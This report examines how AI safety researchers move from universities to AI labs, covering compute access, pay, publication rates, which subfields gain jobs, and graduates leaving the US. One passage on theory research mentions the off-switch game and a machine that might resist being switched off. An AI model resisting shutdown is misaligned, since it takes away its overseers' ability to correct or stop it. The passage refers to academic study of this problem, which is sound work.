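The labs also have the models and the computers. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. Akcigit and colleagues argue that few universities can afford the fixed costs of modern AI research. Someone who wants to study how a frontier model behaves during training has almost no options outside the labs.

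Plenty of safety research doesn't require the access that comes with joining an AI company. Anthropic's fellows, for example, have worked on open models, and UK AISI's testers get early access to some models without joining a company. The case for joining a company to get access is strongest for work on training methods and unreleased models, and much weaker for theory, evaluation methods or research on a model's internal workings.

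Graduates who join AI labs do not necessarily work on safety. Most of the early Open Philanthropy fellows at frontier labs are not clearly working on it. If Olson's tally is roughly right, about 29 of every 30 people at the labs she counted work on something else. A graduate with safety training may make an ordinary product team more careful, or may help it build more capable models sooner. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often.

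Researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more, relative to their earlier pay, than similar people who moved between universities. Some would move for the pay alone, so moving to industry does not by itself prove that researchers think they can do more good at a company.

### What universities and the public might lose

In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, an essay in *Nature*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that scientific institutions should build collaborative teams around a mission instead of competing for stars. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a version of the same essay, they warn that the loss of academics threatens curiosity-driven research, as well as independent criticism and ethical scrutiny of AI.

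In a model based on nearly seven million papers, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio compares two extremes and does not mean that most highly cited young researchers leave. But those researchers are often new professors with their first doctoral students, so universities may be losing people just as they begin to train others.

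There is fairly strong evidence that researchers publish less after leaving academia for industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities, so both groups had changed jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, since their chance of producing any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points.

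Nationally, industry employed 68% of AI researchers by 2019 but produced only about 32% of AI papers. This means academic researchers produced four to five times as many papers per person as industry researchers, up from about two and a half times as many in 2001.

Graduates who join companies may also publish less original papers. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Part of this decline could reflect what companies allow researchers to publish, since a researcher may do more original work than before but put it straight into a product.

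Safety research could be an exception. Labs have some reason to share safety results, which help their reputation and give away little commercial advantage. Most of Anthropic's past fellows have published their work. But a company has much less reason to publish a result that makes its own model look dangerous, and outsiders can't tell from a count of published papers whether such results have been withheld.

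Companies also study different subjects from academics. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that corporate safety research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing more than on problems that appear in use, such as bias. People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk might welcome that emphasis, while those who worry about how existing systems treat job applicants or patients would want more academics to stay in academia.

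Independent criticism also comes from outside universities. Non-profits are the largest employer in the 2025 count, and a quarter of CHAI's graduates work at them. METR and UK AISI can examine models more closely than most professors can. But these organisations face pressures that a tenured professor studying an open model does not. Many non-profits depend on a few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, and an outside tester who needs a company's permission to examine its models has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

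Supervisors who leave are harder to replace. One estimate from spring 2026 projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish short safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field at the 2025 count. But employers report a shortage of senior researchers able to guide these fellows. Labs supply some of the mentors, including Bowman, but only for a few months at a time.

### Which subjects gain and lose

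Some branches of safety research have more jobs outside universities than others. In the 2025 count, organisations classed under interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) had about 120 technical staff, while those classed under agent foundations (the use of mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner would behave) had eight. The comparison is crude because each organisation has only one label, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count under interpretability. Even so, a student who enjoys both subjects can see that interpretability has more jobs.

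Theory needs little computing power, which should make it well suited to universities. But if the labs draw most students to work on large models, fewer people will be qualified to teach theory later. CHAI's early work included theory such as the off-switch game, yet three of its four graduates who became professors work mainly on robotics. Their students will learn how robots can work safely around people, but few will learn how to reason about a machine that might resist being switched off.

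The flow of graduates to labs also separates safety research from related subjects. A university has lawyers, psychologists and philosophers on the same campus, and students can take their courses or ask them to join a thesis committee. Labs also employ some people from these fields, but the company decides which questions it will pay them to answer.

### Graduates who leave the country

Foreign-born researchers account for much of the growth in the number of AI researchers in US industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that the American-born share fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, while the Chinese-born share rose from 15% to 19% and the Indian-born share from 8% to 10%. The number of American-born researchers still more than doubled, because the total grew from about 7,500 to 18,000.

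Most foreign graduates of American universities stay in the country for a long time. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked the theses of people who earned science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers, and used the addresses on those papers to identify the country where they worked. About 10% had left the United States five years after graduating and 25% after 15 years, although foreign citizens made up more than 40% of graduates for most of the period. Among those with AI-related theses, between 20% and 30% had left after 15 years.

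Among 2015–2019 graduates who left the United States within five years, about half went to Asia, most often to China, and about a third went to Europe. In their first five years, those who stayed published 2.5% more papers than those who left and received about 10% more patent citations per paper. They may have been stronger researchers to begin with, or working in the United States may have helped them.

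The United States keeps much of the commercial benefit even when people leave. American organisations make about 70% of the patent citations to papers that emigrants wrote before leaving, and 50% of the citations to papers they wrote afterwards. The new home country's share rises only from 2% to 10%. Patents are a poor measure of safety research, but the pattern probably holds for published safety methods too, because most companies that can use them on frontier models are American.

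These figures are least informative about graduates who join frontier labs, because Shvadron and colleagues included only people with at least five linked papers, and researchers who move to industry publish much less. A Berkeley graduate who goes straight to a lab's London office and stops publishing would probably not appear in the data. The study also follows people who graduated by 2019, and most of them made their decisions before the visa restrictions of 2025.

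Where graduates live and hold citizenship matters more to governments than where their papers are cited. The American testing centre and the EU AI Office can hire few foreigners, so a Chinese or Indian graduate of an American safety group who wants to work in government will often have to go home. If their home country is building its own testing body, it would gain a researcher trained at American expense. The United States would lose that researcher, though its own agency could not easily have hired them.
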